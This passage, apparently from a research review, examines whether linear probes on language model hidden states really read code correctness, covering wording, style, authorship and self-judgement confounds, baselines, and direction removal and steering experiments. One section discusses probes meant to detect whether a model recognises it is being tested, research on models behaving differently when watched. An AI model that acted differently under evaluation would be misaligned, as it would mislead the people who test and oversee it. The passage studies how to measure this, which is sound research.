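Even at matched positions, a probe may respond to a particular word. In a test on Qwen3-4B, Merzouk and colleagues found that the predicted number of remaining tokens rose by an average of 72.8 when the model wrote "Wait", which often introduces a correction. At similar positions in other answers, it fell by 0.7. The model's activations may have reflected a longer remaining answer, or the probe may give a high weight to the token "Wait". The researchers note that their comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. A probe that predicts whether code works could respond to a word such as "fixed" in the same way.

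The instructions around a task can have an even larger effect. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studies probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. The usual method computes the mean difference between hidden states from prompts that announce a test and those from prompts that resemble ordinary use. Two studies that used the resulting scores reached opposite conclusions about whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

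Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, then paired them in all 36 combinations, keeping the task text identical. For each pair, he built a direction for each of four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how well it separated 400 other prompts. The correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, depending only on the wording. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Both published results fell within this range.

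A correlation over four models is fragile. But when Noël split the test prompts in half, the two halves gave similar trends for each wording, so the pattern was not just noise from the choice of prompts. Two other model families also showed correlations of both signs, although most wordings gave a positive one in each.

The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions built with the same wording from different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. For directions built with different wordings, the average was 0.3749, an angle of about 68 degrees. Using more tasks would not fix this, since a single task was enough to find a wording's direction almost exactly. Noël estimates that a sound comparison between models needs about nine pairs of wordings if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

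This problem is less severe for program properties, because the labels come from running code and do not depend on how a researcher phrases a prompt. But the probe is still trained on hidden states produced under particular instructions, and prompt framing can also affect probes for code correctness. The gap Silva and colleagues found between Qwen and Laguna might differ under other instructions. Repeating the experiment with several versions of the agent's prompt would show how stable the gap is.

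Noël's test prompts also show why controlling for length is not enough. Length alone separated the "test" prompts from the "ordinary use" prompts with an AUC of 0.595. A classifier that used only which words appeared in each prompt scored 0.993, partly because of words such as "choices" in one set and "write" in the other. Residualizing on length would have left nearly all of this difference.

### Baselines built from surface features

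A classifier trained on surface features, such as word counts, shows how well someone could predict the label without the model's hidden states. Merzouk and colleagues predicted answer length in this way, using the prompt's length and words. Their error was 50.5 tokens, halfway between the errors of the best constant guess and the hidden-state probe.

Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, asks for a much stronger baseline. He wanted to know whether a probe could tell that a model had seen benchmark questions during training, by comparing its hidden states on those questions with its hidden states on new ones. The two sets of questions might also differ in topic or style, so his baseline combines four kinds of features:

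- the average of the prompt's token vectors before the first layer, which contains no information from attention or later processing
- the frequencies of short character sequences
- simple counts and ratios, including length, digits, punctuation and word variety
- statistics on how predictable the text is to a different language model, which has not seen the questions

The baseline uses the same type of classifier and the same data split as the probe. For code, it would make sense to add as inputs the programming language, the latest printed test result and the number of edits so far.

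Braun tested the method of subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's and attributing the difference to the model. The test used simulated data in which the model had seen none of the questions, so any positive finding was a false alarm. A sound method should have given false alarms about 5% of the time.

| Features in the baseline | Baseline accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3% |
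| 400 | 60.9% | 53% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 99% |

The larger baselines did worse because they had to estimate more weights from the same number of examples, and their lower accuracy made the probe look better. A researcher who adds thousands of word counts to make a baseline stricter may therefore make it easier to beat. It helps to tune the baseline as carefully as the probe and to report the best of several sizes. As a further check, *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models develop during training, fits the same classifier to random numbers, with as many columns as the hidden states have coordinates. This shows how much a classifier of that size can gain by chance.

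Braun avoids the subtraction by comparing layers with one another. If B is the baseline's accuracy, then

(accuracy at layer 20 − B) − (accuracy at layer 1 − B) = accuracy at layer 20 − accuracy at layer 1

so errors in B no longer matter. The gain from layer 1 to the middle layers in Silva and colleagues' probes is a comparison of this kind. But surface features can themselves become easier to read in deeper layers. When Braun simulated a strong version of this effect, comparing layers gave false alarms 72% of the time.

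His remedy is a placebo comparison. He splits the new questions into two groups that differ in surface features, measures how well probes separate them at each layer, and subtracts this pattern from the main result. This reduced false alarms to 5% in the simulations. For code, a researcher could compare two groups of failing programs that differ in length and wording about as much as passing programs differ from failing ones.

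The correction was much less precise on real models. When Braun repeated it with different random splits on models whose developers had deliberately trained them on benchmark questions, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the main test's result did under shuffled labels. His only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075 when he treated the correction as exact and 0.0745 when he allowed for its uncertainty.

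## Code style and the model's own judgement as sources of false signal

Two programs for the same task can differ in style as well as correctness. One may be a single dense line and the other a long commented loop. If programs in one style usually pass, a probe can rank programs correctly from style alone. The hidden state may also reflect whether the model would judge a program correct, and that judgement is often wrong. Comparing programs within a task controls for the task's difficulty, but not for style or the model's judgement.

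### A test in which the right answer has a different author

*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess et al., 2025) uses a multiple-choice test for code. Each question gives a task and four programs, only one of them correct. The correct program is always the benchmark's reference solution, and the wrong ones are failed attempts by language models. The failed attempts came from Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 457 BigCodeBench tasks, and from three small models for 151 HumanEval tasks.

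The researchers paired each reference solution with a failed attempt and took the first principal component of the differences as a direction. They then scored the four programs for each new task along this direction. Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the reference solution scored highest on 50% to 56% of BigCodeBench tasks and 41% to 61% of HumanEval tasks, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

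In this test, authorship predicts correctness perfectly, so a direction that only separated reference solutions from other code could score 100%. *Show and Tell* (2025) reviews studies in which code from language models differs measurably from human code in naming, complexity and verbosity, even when both pass the tests. The probed models' token probabilities also suggest a large difference on BigCodeBench, where the reference solution was the most probable of the four programs only 5% to 6% of the time, far below the 25% expected by chance. On HumanEval, the figure was 21% to 37%.

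In another test, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues removed the difference in authorship by having each model write all ten candidate programs for a task. They then picked the program that scored highest along the direction. On BigCodeBench, this did worse than picking at random for all four models. Mistral's chosen programs passed on about 5 of 367 tasks, compared with 13 for random picks, and OpenCoder's passed on 25, compared with 28. These differences are small because the models could rarely solve the tasks. On HumanEval, picking by the direction did better than picking at random for two models, equally well for one and worse for the other.

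### Testing 576 configurations

In August 2026, Ribeiro and colleagues returned to the multiple-choice test to see how much the result depends on the method. They varied how they constructed the direction, which token they read, how they worded the prompt and which data they used for fitting. Across four models and two benchmarks, this gave 576 configurations.

They used three kinds of prompt, which they call framings:

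- The neutral framing contains only the task and the code.
- The concept framing also tells the model to consider "the amount of correctness" in the code.
- The function framing tells the model to write a correct implementation, followed by the correct program, or an incorrect one, followed by the wrong program.

The function framing gives away the label, so the researchers used it only to fit directions and never to test them.

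Using the mean difference instead of the first principal component was the only choice of method that worked better on both benchmarks. The best framing and the best token depended on the benchmark, as these mean-difference results for OpenCoder show. Each row uses the same framing for fitting and testing.

| Hidden state | Framing | BigCodeBench (%) | HumanEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | neutral | 48.6 | 65.4 |
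| Last token | concept | 65.1 | 54.0 |
| Average over response | neutral | 74.8 | 63.7 |
| Average over response | concept | 67.0 | 54.3 |

At the last token, the concept framing raises accuracy by 16.5 points on BigCodeBench and lowers it by 11.4 on HumanEval. Accuracy can also fall when a probe is fitted under one framing and tested under another. With averaged hidden states on BigCodeBench, fitting under the neutral framing and testing under the concept framing gives 50.6% instead of 74.8%.

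Even small changes to the prompt may affect the score. The 2025 configuration originally scored 50% to 56% on BigCodeBench, and the researchers reproduced those figures. In the new experiments, which assembled the prompts differently, the same configuration scored 40% to 43%.

The source of the fitting data mattered most on BigCodeBench, where it accounted for 75% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 18% on HumanEval. Directions fitted on BigCodeBench itself averaged 52%. Those fitted on MBPP+, a set of beginner-level tasks, averaged 35%, and those fitted on a synthetic set of tasks and solutions written entirely by a language model averaged 22%. The MBPP+ pairs again contrast a reference solution with a language model's failed attempt, whereas a language model wrote both solutions in each synthetic pair. We would expect this ordering if part of the score came from style, although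 the synthetic set is also very small and its tasks are simpler.

### Pairs that differ only in the fault

Ribeiro and colleagues expected a cleaner direction from pairs that differ only in the error. They built these pairs in four steps:

1. Make one small change to a reference solution with one of 20 mutation operators, such as replacing `+` with `-`, changing a constant, deleting a statement or returning `None`. A type check blocks changes that would crash trivially, such as subtracting one string from another.
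2. Run the benchmark's tests on each changed program, or mutant, and keep only those that fail. This left 27,928 mutants for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.
3. Have Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rewrite each mutant with different names and structure but the same behavior.
4. Run the tests again and keep a rewrite only if it fails in the same way as its mutant. This left 9,585 rewrites for BigCodeBench and 1,262 for HumanEval.

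For a function that returns an average, the three versions might be:

```python
def mean(xs):                      # reference solution
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)

def mean(xs):                      # mutant
    return sum(xs) / (len(xs) + 1)

def mean(values):                  # rewritten mutant
    count = len(values) + 1
    return sum(values) / count
```

Both faulty versions return 3 for `[2, 4, 6]`, where the right answer is 4.

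The researchers fitted mean-difference directions on these pairs, with and without the rewrites. They tested the directions on held-out pairs of the same kind and on the original choice among four programs. The table averages over models, tokens and framings.

| Fitted on | Held-out pairs (%) | BigCodeBench, one of four (%) | HumanEval, one of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench mutants | 83.3 | 19.6 | 29.8 |
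| BigCodeBench mutants and rewrites | 81.7 | 19.0 | 30.0 |
| HumanEval mutants | 71.6 | 22.2 | 47.6 |
| HumanEval mutants and rewrites | 71.1 | 21.3 | 48.5 |
| The tested benchmark's ordinary pairs | – | 56.7 | 52.8 |

In all four models, the direction learned from BigCodeBench mutants separates new mutants well but does worse than guessing on the benchmark's own candidates. On HumanEval, using mutants lowers the score by only about five points.

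The 83.3% and 56.7% aren't directly comparable, because the held-out test used one mutant per task, so guessing would score 50%. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, choosing correctly among four programs 56.7% of the time would mean winning about 77% of two-way comparisons. By that estimate, the mutants are only a little easier to separate than the ordinary candidates.

Part of the failure comes from the choice of layer, because the layer that best separates mutants is not the best one for ranking independent attempts. When the researchers chose the layer on held-out BigCodeBench tasks instead, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 32.9%. That is above chance, so a little of the signal transfers, but still far below 56.7%.

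### Two explanations for the failed transfer

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy is a different problem from judging an independent attempt. A failed attempt may use a different algorithm and structure, and a direction fitted on tiny edits was not fitted on such differences. They also acknowledge that artificial faults may not resemble the mistakes that models make.

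Alternatively, the ordinary direction may do well because it tracks code style. If so, the mutants removed the difference in authorship that produced much of the 56.7%, and the lower figure is closer to how well the direction tracks correctness. The results on each model's own programs and on the synthetic pairs fit this explanation.

The rewrites are some evidence against it. They add wrong programs in a language model's wording to the fitting data, which should have made the direction track the difference between reference solutions and model-written code more closely. Yet even with the layer chosen on BigCodeBench, accuracy on that benchmark barely changed (32.7% with rewrites and 32.9% without). However, a rewritten mutant probably keeps the reference solution's algorithm, so it may not look much like an independent attempt.

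Neither explanation accounts for why the mutant direction falls below chance. The direction may partly track how predictable the code is, though the study does not test this. A random edit usually makes code less predictable, so a correct program tends to be more predictable than its mutant. On BigCodeBench, however, the token probabilities in the 2025 study show that the more predictable program is nearly always a wrong one. A direction that favored predictable code would therefore separate correct programs from mutants well but choose wrong programs on BigCodeBench. It would reduce accuracy less on HumanEval, where predictability has little connection with correctness. Subtracting the effect of average token probability from the hidden states would test this explanation.

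To decide between correctness and style, researchers could apply the ordinary direction to pairs in which the two come apart:

| Pair | If the direction reads correctness | If it reads style |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution and a model's passing program | about 50% each | reference scores higher |
| Passing and failing programs by the same model | passing program scores higher | about 50% each |
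| A model's rewrite of the reference and a failing program by that model | rewrite scores higher | close to 50% each |
| A model's failing program and a minimal repair of it | repair scores higher | about 50% each |

The first pair is the most direct test of style, since both programs are correct. Comparing programs by the same model does not remove style completely. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark study of code generation, found that models whose code is more often correct also write code closer to the reference solutions. If the same holds among one model's attempts, similarity to the reference could also help a probe tell that model's correct programs from its incorrect ones.

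Pairing a model's incorrect program with a repaired version would help because it keeps the algorithm fixed and uses a mistake that a model made. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, created such pairs by automatically repairing two models' incorrect LiveCodeBench programs, in order to label the faulty lines. Repair pairs also complement mutant pairs because the edited program is the correct one instead of the incorrect one, so a probe that detects signs of editing could not do well on both.

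### When correctness and the model's verdict disagree

A probe that passed all these tests might still be detecting the model's own verdict on the program. If the model usually judges its answers correctly, a probe for the verdict will also predict correctness. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated correctness from the verdict by examining cases where the model misjudged its own answer. The data were math problems and questions about which actor played a film character, not code.

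Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question eight times. For questions with both right and wrong answers, Lu kept one of each and saved the hidden state at the last token of the answer. Only then did the model have to say, in a separate turn, whether it believed the answer was correct. The model's probability of "Yes" had to be at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers, and Lu dropped the question otherwise. This gives four groups:

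| | Model says "Yes" | Model says "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

With μ as the average hidden state of a group, Lu defined three directions:

W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

W_meta = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2

W_truth = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2

W_mix compares correct answers that the model accepts with wrong answers that it rejects, so correctness and the model's verdict change together. W_meta compares accepted with rejected answers, weighting correct and wrong answers equally. W_truth compares correct with wrong answers, weighting the two verdicts equally. W_mix is the sum of W_meta and W_truth.

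The test uses only group B, the correct answers that the model rejects, and group C, the wrong answers that it accepts. A probe for correctness should give higher scores to B, while a probe for the model's verdict should give higher scores to C.

Lu also tried the plain mean difference between all correct and all wrong answers, which does not use the verdict. The table shows how well each direction, fitted on one subject, ranked groups B and C in the other, measured by AUC averaged over the middle and later layers.

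| Model | Fitted on → tested on | W_meta ranks by verdict | W_truth ranks by correctness | Plain mean difference ranks by verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | math → films | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.722 |
| | films → math | 0.670 | 0.368 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | math → films | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.794 |
| | films → math | 0.572 | 0.434 | 0.567 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | math → films | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.721 |
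| | films → math | 0.781 | 0.215 | 0.788 |
| OLMo-3-7B | math → films | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.874 |
| | films → math | 0.776 | 0.441 | 0.686 |

In all eight cases, the direction fitted only on correctness ranked the wrong but accepted answers above the correct but rejected ones. W_truth did the same, which is why its AUC for correctness is below 0.5.

A small calculation shows how correctness labels can produce a direction that follows the verdict. Qwen2.5-7B accepted 84% of its correct film answers and 41% of its wrong ones. Suppose correctness moves the hidden state by α in one direction or its opposite, and the verdict moves it by β along a perpendicular direction. The mean difference between correct and wrong answers is then 2α along the correctness direction and 0.875β along the verdict direction. Its average score for group B minus that for group C is

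4α² − 1.75β²

which is negative if β is more than about 1.5 times α. A verdict signal that strong reverses the ranking, even though the labels contain only correctness.

W_truth should avoid this problem, because averaging over both verdicts cancels the verdict's contribution. But if the correctness and verdict directions overlap at an angle θ, the gap becomes 4α² − 4αβ cos θ, which is negative whenever β cos θ is greater than α. Such overlap would explain why, in seven of eight tests, W_truth ranked most of the disagreements wrongly even within one subject.

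The hidden states may still contain information about correctness itself. Lu ran a regression on all four groups, comparing answers to the same question. Scores along W_truth rose with correctness (coefficients of 0.10 to 0.23), though more strongly with the verdict (0.35 to 0.69).

W_meta still transferred better than W_truth in all eight cases when Lu matched the lengths of the texts, subtracted the effects of answer probability and answer length, and removed differences between questions. The sample is selective, though, because it includes only questions that had both a right and a wrong answer and a confident verdict on each. For OLMo, only 362 of 5,549 math problems qualified. The results therefore do not show how often a correctness probe would mislead someone in ordinary use.

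### What the same test would look like for code

In a version for code, a model would write several programs per task, and the researcher would run tests to see which work. The researcher would save the model's hidden state at the end of each program, before asking the model whether the program works. A probe fitted on passing and failing programs would then have to rank working programs that the model rejects above faulty programs for the same task that the model accepts.

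Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, collected both kinds of label for programs written by Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. They asked the model whether each program was correct, and recorded whether the program passed its tests and whether the model's "Yes" or "No" was right. But their probes read the last token of that question, where the verdict is bound to be easy to read because the model is about to give it. Lu's earlier reading point would be a fairer test. Campos and colleagues also found that predictors of program correctness transferred between benchmarks largely by recognizing problems on which the model tends to fail, and were much less able to rank programs for the same problem.

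With code, researchers could also change the model's verdict without changing what the program does. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that longer variable names and comments asserting that the code is correct made language models judge programs more favorably. If a faulty program's probe score rose after such a change, the probe would be reading something other than correctness. To test whether the probe was reading the verdict or the style, researchers could compare programs whose verdict changed with programs that got the same new names but kept their old verdict.

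A program's style and the model's verdict on it can also bias a probe in opposite directions. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), every judge model underestimated the correctness of human-written code. A probe that followed such verdicts would tend to do badly where the correct program is a human-written reference solution. The HumanEval results of Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues fit this. Choosing the program that the model was most likely to call correct in a true-or-false question succeeded 7% to 27% of the time, compared with 41% to 61% for the hidden-state direction. The direction clearly captured something beyond the stated verdict, which may have been style.

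For the coding agents that Silva and colleagues studied, the model's own judgement is probably a greater concern than code style, because the same agent writes both the passing and the failing versions and often states whether it thinks the bug is fixed. Researchers could test for this by asking the agent for its judgement in a separate copy of the conversation after each edit, then scoring the probe only where that judgement disagrees with the test results.

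### Mutants in diffusion language models

A September 2026 study combines a stricter mutation test with a comparison against the model's own confidence. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, examined diffusion language models, which start from a partly hidden text and fill in its positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. The probes used the mean difference between passing and failing programs, with hidden states averaged over the response. (Adding this direction to the activations did not improve the code.)

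On programs that the models wrote themselves, the best layer's AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 across six models. The researchers compared only attempts at the same problem by the same model, so differences in problem difficulty or authorship cannot explain these scores.

They then tested DiffuCoder-7B on mutants that still compile, matching passing and failing programs by the kind of edit. In Ribeiro and colleagues' pairs, only the wrong program was edited, whereas here both the passing and the failing programs were mutants. In a function that finds the largest number in a list, for example, changing `x > best` to `x >= best` is harmless, but changing `i < n` to `i <= n` may make the loop run past the end of the list. A probe that only detects edits cannot tell these two mutants apart.

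| Programs | Number | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Mutants of MBPP+ solutions | 392 | 0.670 |
| Mutants of HumanEval+ solutions | 334 | 0.692 |

An earlier test on mutants of the model's own code gave 0.774. These scores are good evidence that broad differences in style are not the whole explanation. They are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same scores they report, and the two sets of mutants in the table cover only 52 and 44 problems. The researchers also do not report whether a direction fitted on mutants can rank ordinary attempts, which the BigCodeBench direction failed to do.

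The model's own confidence could also explain the probe's scores. On 95 programs that DiffuCoder wrote for 19 problems, the probe had an AUC of 0.842, and a simple measure of the model's certainty about each token had an AUC of 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, the probe scored 0.677 and the average probability of the program's tokens scored 0.703. Miglani and colleagues report these comparisons only for programs that the models wrote. Confidence could be an even stronger alternative explanation on mutants, because an edit such as `i <= n` breaks a very common pattern, and the model may assign it a low probability without computing what the loop does.

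## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can read information that the rest of the model ignores. Suppose the later layers respond to only one weighted sum of the hidden state, u·h, while the probe's score is w·h, where w is a unit vector. Moving the hidden state a distance α along w changes u·h by α(u·w). If u and w are at right angles, this change is zero, and the model's output stays the same however accurate the probe is. Real layers respond nonlinearly to many directions, so researchers have to change the hidden state and observe how the output changes.

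The results are often hard to interpret because moving a hidden state along one direction also changes every other signal that shares that direction, which researchers call entanglement. In the earlier example with two signals, the mean difference between passing and failing programs was (2, 2.4). A failing program from a hard task has an average hidden state of (−1, −2), and adding the mean difference gives (1, 0.4). This moves the program signal fully from "fails" to "passes", but it also moves the difficulty signal 60% of the way from "hard" to "easy", so either could be the cause if the model's output changes.

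### Removing a direction

The simplest test removes the probe's direction from the hidden state while the model runs. With ŵ as the probe's weights scaled to length 1, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

Researchers then measure how much the model's performance on its task drops. They commonly take a large drop as evidence that the model needs the information, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

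Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that neither conclusion follows, because the information is usually still there. He trained small four-layer models of five kinds, including transformers and recurrent networks, on three synthetic tasks:

- parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s has contained an odd number of 1s so far
- shuffling, which is the order of three objects after a series of swaps and rotations
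- brackets, which is how deeply nested the current position is

After removing the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered hidden states. In 58 of 60 trained models, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original. For one kind of model on parity, the accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after.

Removing the direction a probe reads may not show whether the model needs the value, even if the model then fails. Suppose the hidden state stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. The model fails if its later layers use the first copy, but its output stays the same if they use the second.

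Jiang instead trained a probe, removed its direction, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe beat chance or he had removed 100 of the 128 dimensions. He then removed all those directions from the running model at once and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. The table gives averages over four training runs. A loss of 1 means the model performed no better than chance.

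| Task | Model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Shuffling | Transformer | 96 | 0.19 (0.17) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Brackets | Transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |

Mamba and Mamba-2 are networks that update a running state instead of using attention. Removing a single direction had lowered these models' performance on parity and shuffling by at most 4.9%, according to the main text, though an appendix lists drops of 19% and 32% for two models on parity. Jiang concludes that the models depend on the representations that had looked unused.

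This is not very surprising for parity and shuffling. In nearly every case, Jiang removed the directions at the last layer, after which only a rescaling step and the output layer remain. If the output layer is linear, as it usually is, it can hardly recover the answer when no linear probe can. However, one of the four Mamba models kept its full accuracy on parity even after a new probe's accuracy had fallen to 0.514, so the probes may have missed something the output layer could still read.

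The bracket result is more informative, because the transformer still has three layers to run. Removing 32 directions gave a loss of 0.83, compared with 0.04 for removing 32 random ones. But 32 directions are a quarter of the hidden state, and they may carry position or other information that the model also uses. The random directions don't control for this, because they match only in number. The test shows that the model uses something in that part of the hidden state, but it doesn't establish whether that is the nesting depth.

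Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, saw this kind of damage in a model answering medical exam questions. Liu trained probes to detect a failure in which the model reasons at length and wrongly answers a question it usually gets right. Erasing this signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while ten random erasures raised it by 0.3 points on average. The direction for this failure shared about 88% with a general direction separating correct from incorrect answers.

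The choice of layer also matters. When Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a small pretrained transformer, on the bracket task, probes read the depth best at the last of its 12 layers. Removing a single direction hurt accuracy most at the eighth layer, lowering it by 30 points. A researcher who tests only the layer with the best probe could miss the layer where the model is most sensitive to the removal.

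### Adding a direction

Steering adds a direction to the hidden state instead of removing one:

h′ = h + αv

The researcher chooses the steering strength α and checks whether the model's output changes as the probe's label would suggest. For example, if the direction v stands for "the code passes", one might expect steering along it to produce more working programs.

Baldwin's early study, *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, used linear probes on a model trained on the board game Othello to find a direction for each square of the board. Adding these directions to the model's activations could flip pieces in its representation of the board, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. But flipping the corner square A1 also flipped its neighbor B2, because the two directions overlapped.

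Baldwin then trained a second model on games in which the players favored one corner of the board. A probe identified the favored corner with 99% accuracy, but the same kind of probe reached 93% on the first model, which had never seen such games, so most of that accuracy could come from where the pieces were. Steering along the probe's direction immediately disturbed the board representation and never fully reversed the model's preference. Stronger steering made the model give similar probabilities to legal and illegal moves.

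### Steering toward correct code

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for correctness directions in Gemma-2-2b as it solved beginner-level Python problems. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for one thing. They chose two directions to predict whether a program would pass, based on how strongly they were active for correct and incorrect programs, and two others for steering, based on how often they were active.

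| Direction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts incorrect code | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
| Predicts correct code | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 |

F1 combines precision (the share of the direction's predictions that are right) and recall (the share of cases it catches). Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the first direction is a reliable error alarm and the second is not. But the model failed about 70% of the problems, so predicting failure every time would also give an F1 of about 0.82. Both directions had an AUC of only about 0.6.

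Steering toward correct code fixed 4.04% of the programs that had been wrong and broke 14.66% of those that had been right. With a pass rate of 29.9%, that is a gain of 2.8 percentage points and a loss of 4.4, so steering every program would lower the pass rate. The researchers suggest steering only when an error seems likely, which would require a better way to detect likely errors. Steering toward incorrect code made the model repeat the digit 8.

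The study also removed the steering directions by editing the model's weights. Without the "correct" direction, 83.6% of the programs that had worked no longer did, compared with 19.0% for a control direction. Much of the output turned into comments or empty text. The model clearly needs this direction to write code, but that doesn't show that the direction represents correctness. It mostly raises the probability of spaces, tabs and other formatting, which any Python program needs. The study also used different directions for predicting and steering, so it doesn't test whether a direction that predicts well can also steer.

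Miglani and colleagues tested whether a model uses what the probe reads by steering DiffuCoder-7B, a diffusion model, along the direction that had ranked the model's own programs well by correctness. Their first experiment compared this direction with ten random ones, and a follow-up used 30 tasks.

| Steering | Pass rate, first experiment | Passing, of 30 | Compiling, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.433 | 15 | 26 |
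| Random direction | 0.429 | 14–15 | 22–24 |
| Toward passing | 0.388 | 14 | 24 |
| Toward failing | 0.298 | 5 | 16 |

Steering toward passing did not help in either experiment, while steering toward failing clearly hurt performance. It hurt more than steering in random directions, so the model is sensitive to this direction in particular. But ten fewer programs compiled, which suggests that steering disrupted the model's general ability to write code. The researchers also trained a new direction to make reference solutions more likely, but only five programs passed when they steered with it.

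Miglani and colleagues suggest that an estimate of whether the whole program works is too general to guide a repair. One failing program needs a different loop condition and another needs a different algorithm, and steering along a single direction can't produce both changes. The model may therefore still use the estimate even if steering it doesn't improve the code. For example, if a coding agent uses the estimate to decide when to stop, steering it toward "passes" should make the agent stop sooner without fixing the bug. To detect this, researchers would have to measure when the agent stops as well as whether its code works.

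Attempts to correct other kinds of error have mostly failed too. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models at six strengths each and corrected no false answers. Liu tried 29 versions of steering on the medical questions, with almost no effect, and steering along the shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. In small tests, Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction for correct reasoning, and none changed the output as intended.

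*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that steering Qwen2-7B along a learned direction changed its accuracy on questions that invite common misconceptions by 9.1 points, while random directions had no significant effect. That figure is the difference in accuracy between the strongest steering one way and the strongest steering the other way. In Miglani and colleagues' first experiment, the same measure gives an effect of 9.0 points even though steering either way made the code worse, so steering results need to be compared with the unsteered model.

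### A case where steering code works

Steering can improve code when different programs need similar fixes. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B write code with fewer security flaws by working with its attention heads, the units within each layer that move information between tokens. For each of five types of flaw, they ranked the heads by how well a probe could use each head's output to distinguish safe code from vulnerable code. They then switched off the 256 top-ranked heads one at a time and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the safe version.

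The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.072 and 0.023. The head with the largest effect ranked no better than about 64th by probe accuracy for any type of flaw. (The correlations might be higher over all 1,024 heads, since the test left out those with the lowest probe scores.) Steering the heads with the largest effects usually worked better than steering those with the best probes, as it did for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets attackers run their own code on a web page:

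| Steering | Vulnerable programs (%) | Correct programs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 90.2 |
| Heads with the best probes | 52.9 | 90.2 |
| Heads with the largest effects | 17.6 | 78.4 |
| The same, plus a correctness direction | 3.9 | 82.3 |

The fall in correctness from 90.2% to 78.4% is what one would expect from entanglement. Yan and Yao reduced it by adding a second direction at the heads that most affected correctness. They based this direction on the difference between correct and incorrect programs, all of which were safe. For unsafe deserialization, in which a program loads data that can run hidden commands, using both directions reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 64.7% to zero and raised correctness from 58.8% to 94.1%.

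These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the settings on the same 51 questions per flaw that they used for the reported results, and a language model judged correctness. When they chose the settings on separate data, steering still beat the untouched model for four of the five flaws. Steering worked worst for flaws that needed many different fixes. Most fixes for unsafe deserialization replace one dangerous function with a safe one, which is much easier to express as a single direction than "make this program correct".

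### Copying a hidden state from another run

Wu and colleagues used activation patching to trace a number through a chain of variables. Steering can push a hidden state to values the model would never produce on its own, a problem that patching avoids.

Chen and colleagues used patching to compare what a probe can read with what the model can read. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on a short Python program and a question about its result, and save the hidden state at the last token after a given layer.
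2. Run the model on the question alone, and replace the last token's hidden state after the same layer with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and see which digit they favor compared with the question alone.

The third step needs the comparison because the question alone biases the model toward the digit 1. If the remaining layers produce the right digit, the saved hidden state held the answer in a form the model could use without access to the code.

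In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a probe can first read the answer an average of 10.7 layers before this second point, a gap of about 38% of the model's depth. Across 16 models, the gap was 24% to 42% of the depth. The definition pushes the average up somewhat, because the second point counts only layers where the probe is also right, so the gap can never be negative. The probe was right first, or at the same layer, in 74.2% of programs.

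A separate test supports the idea that the hidden state changes at the second point. The researchers copied hidden states into a different prompt and let the model choose any token, not just a digit. With states from before the second point, the model answered correctly 3% to 18% of the time, depending on the layer and the kind of program. With states from the second point, it answered correctly 20% to 44% of the time.

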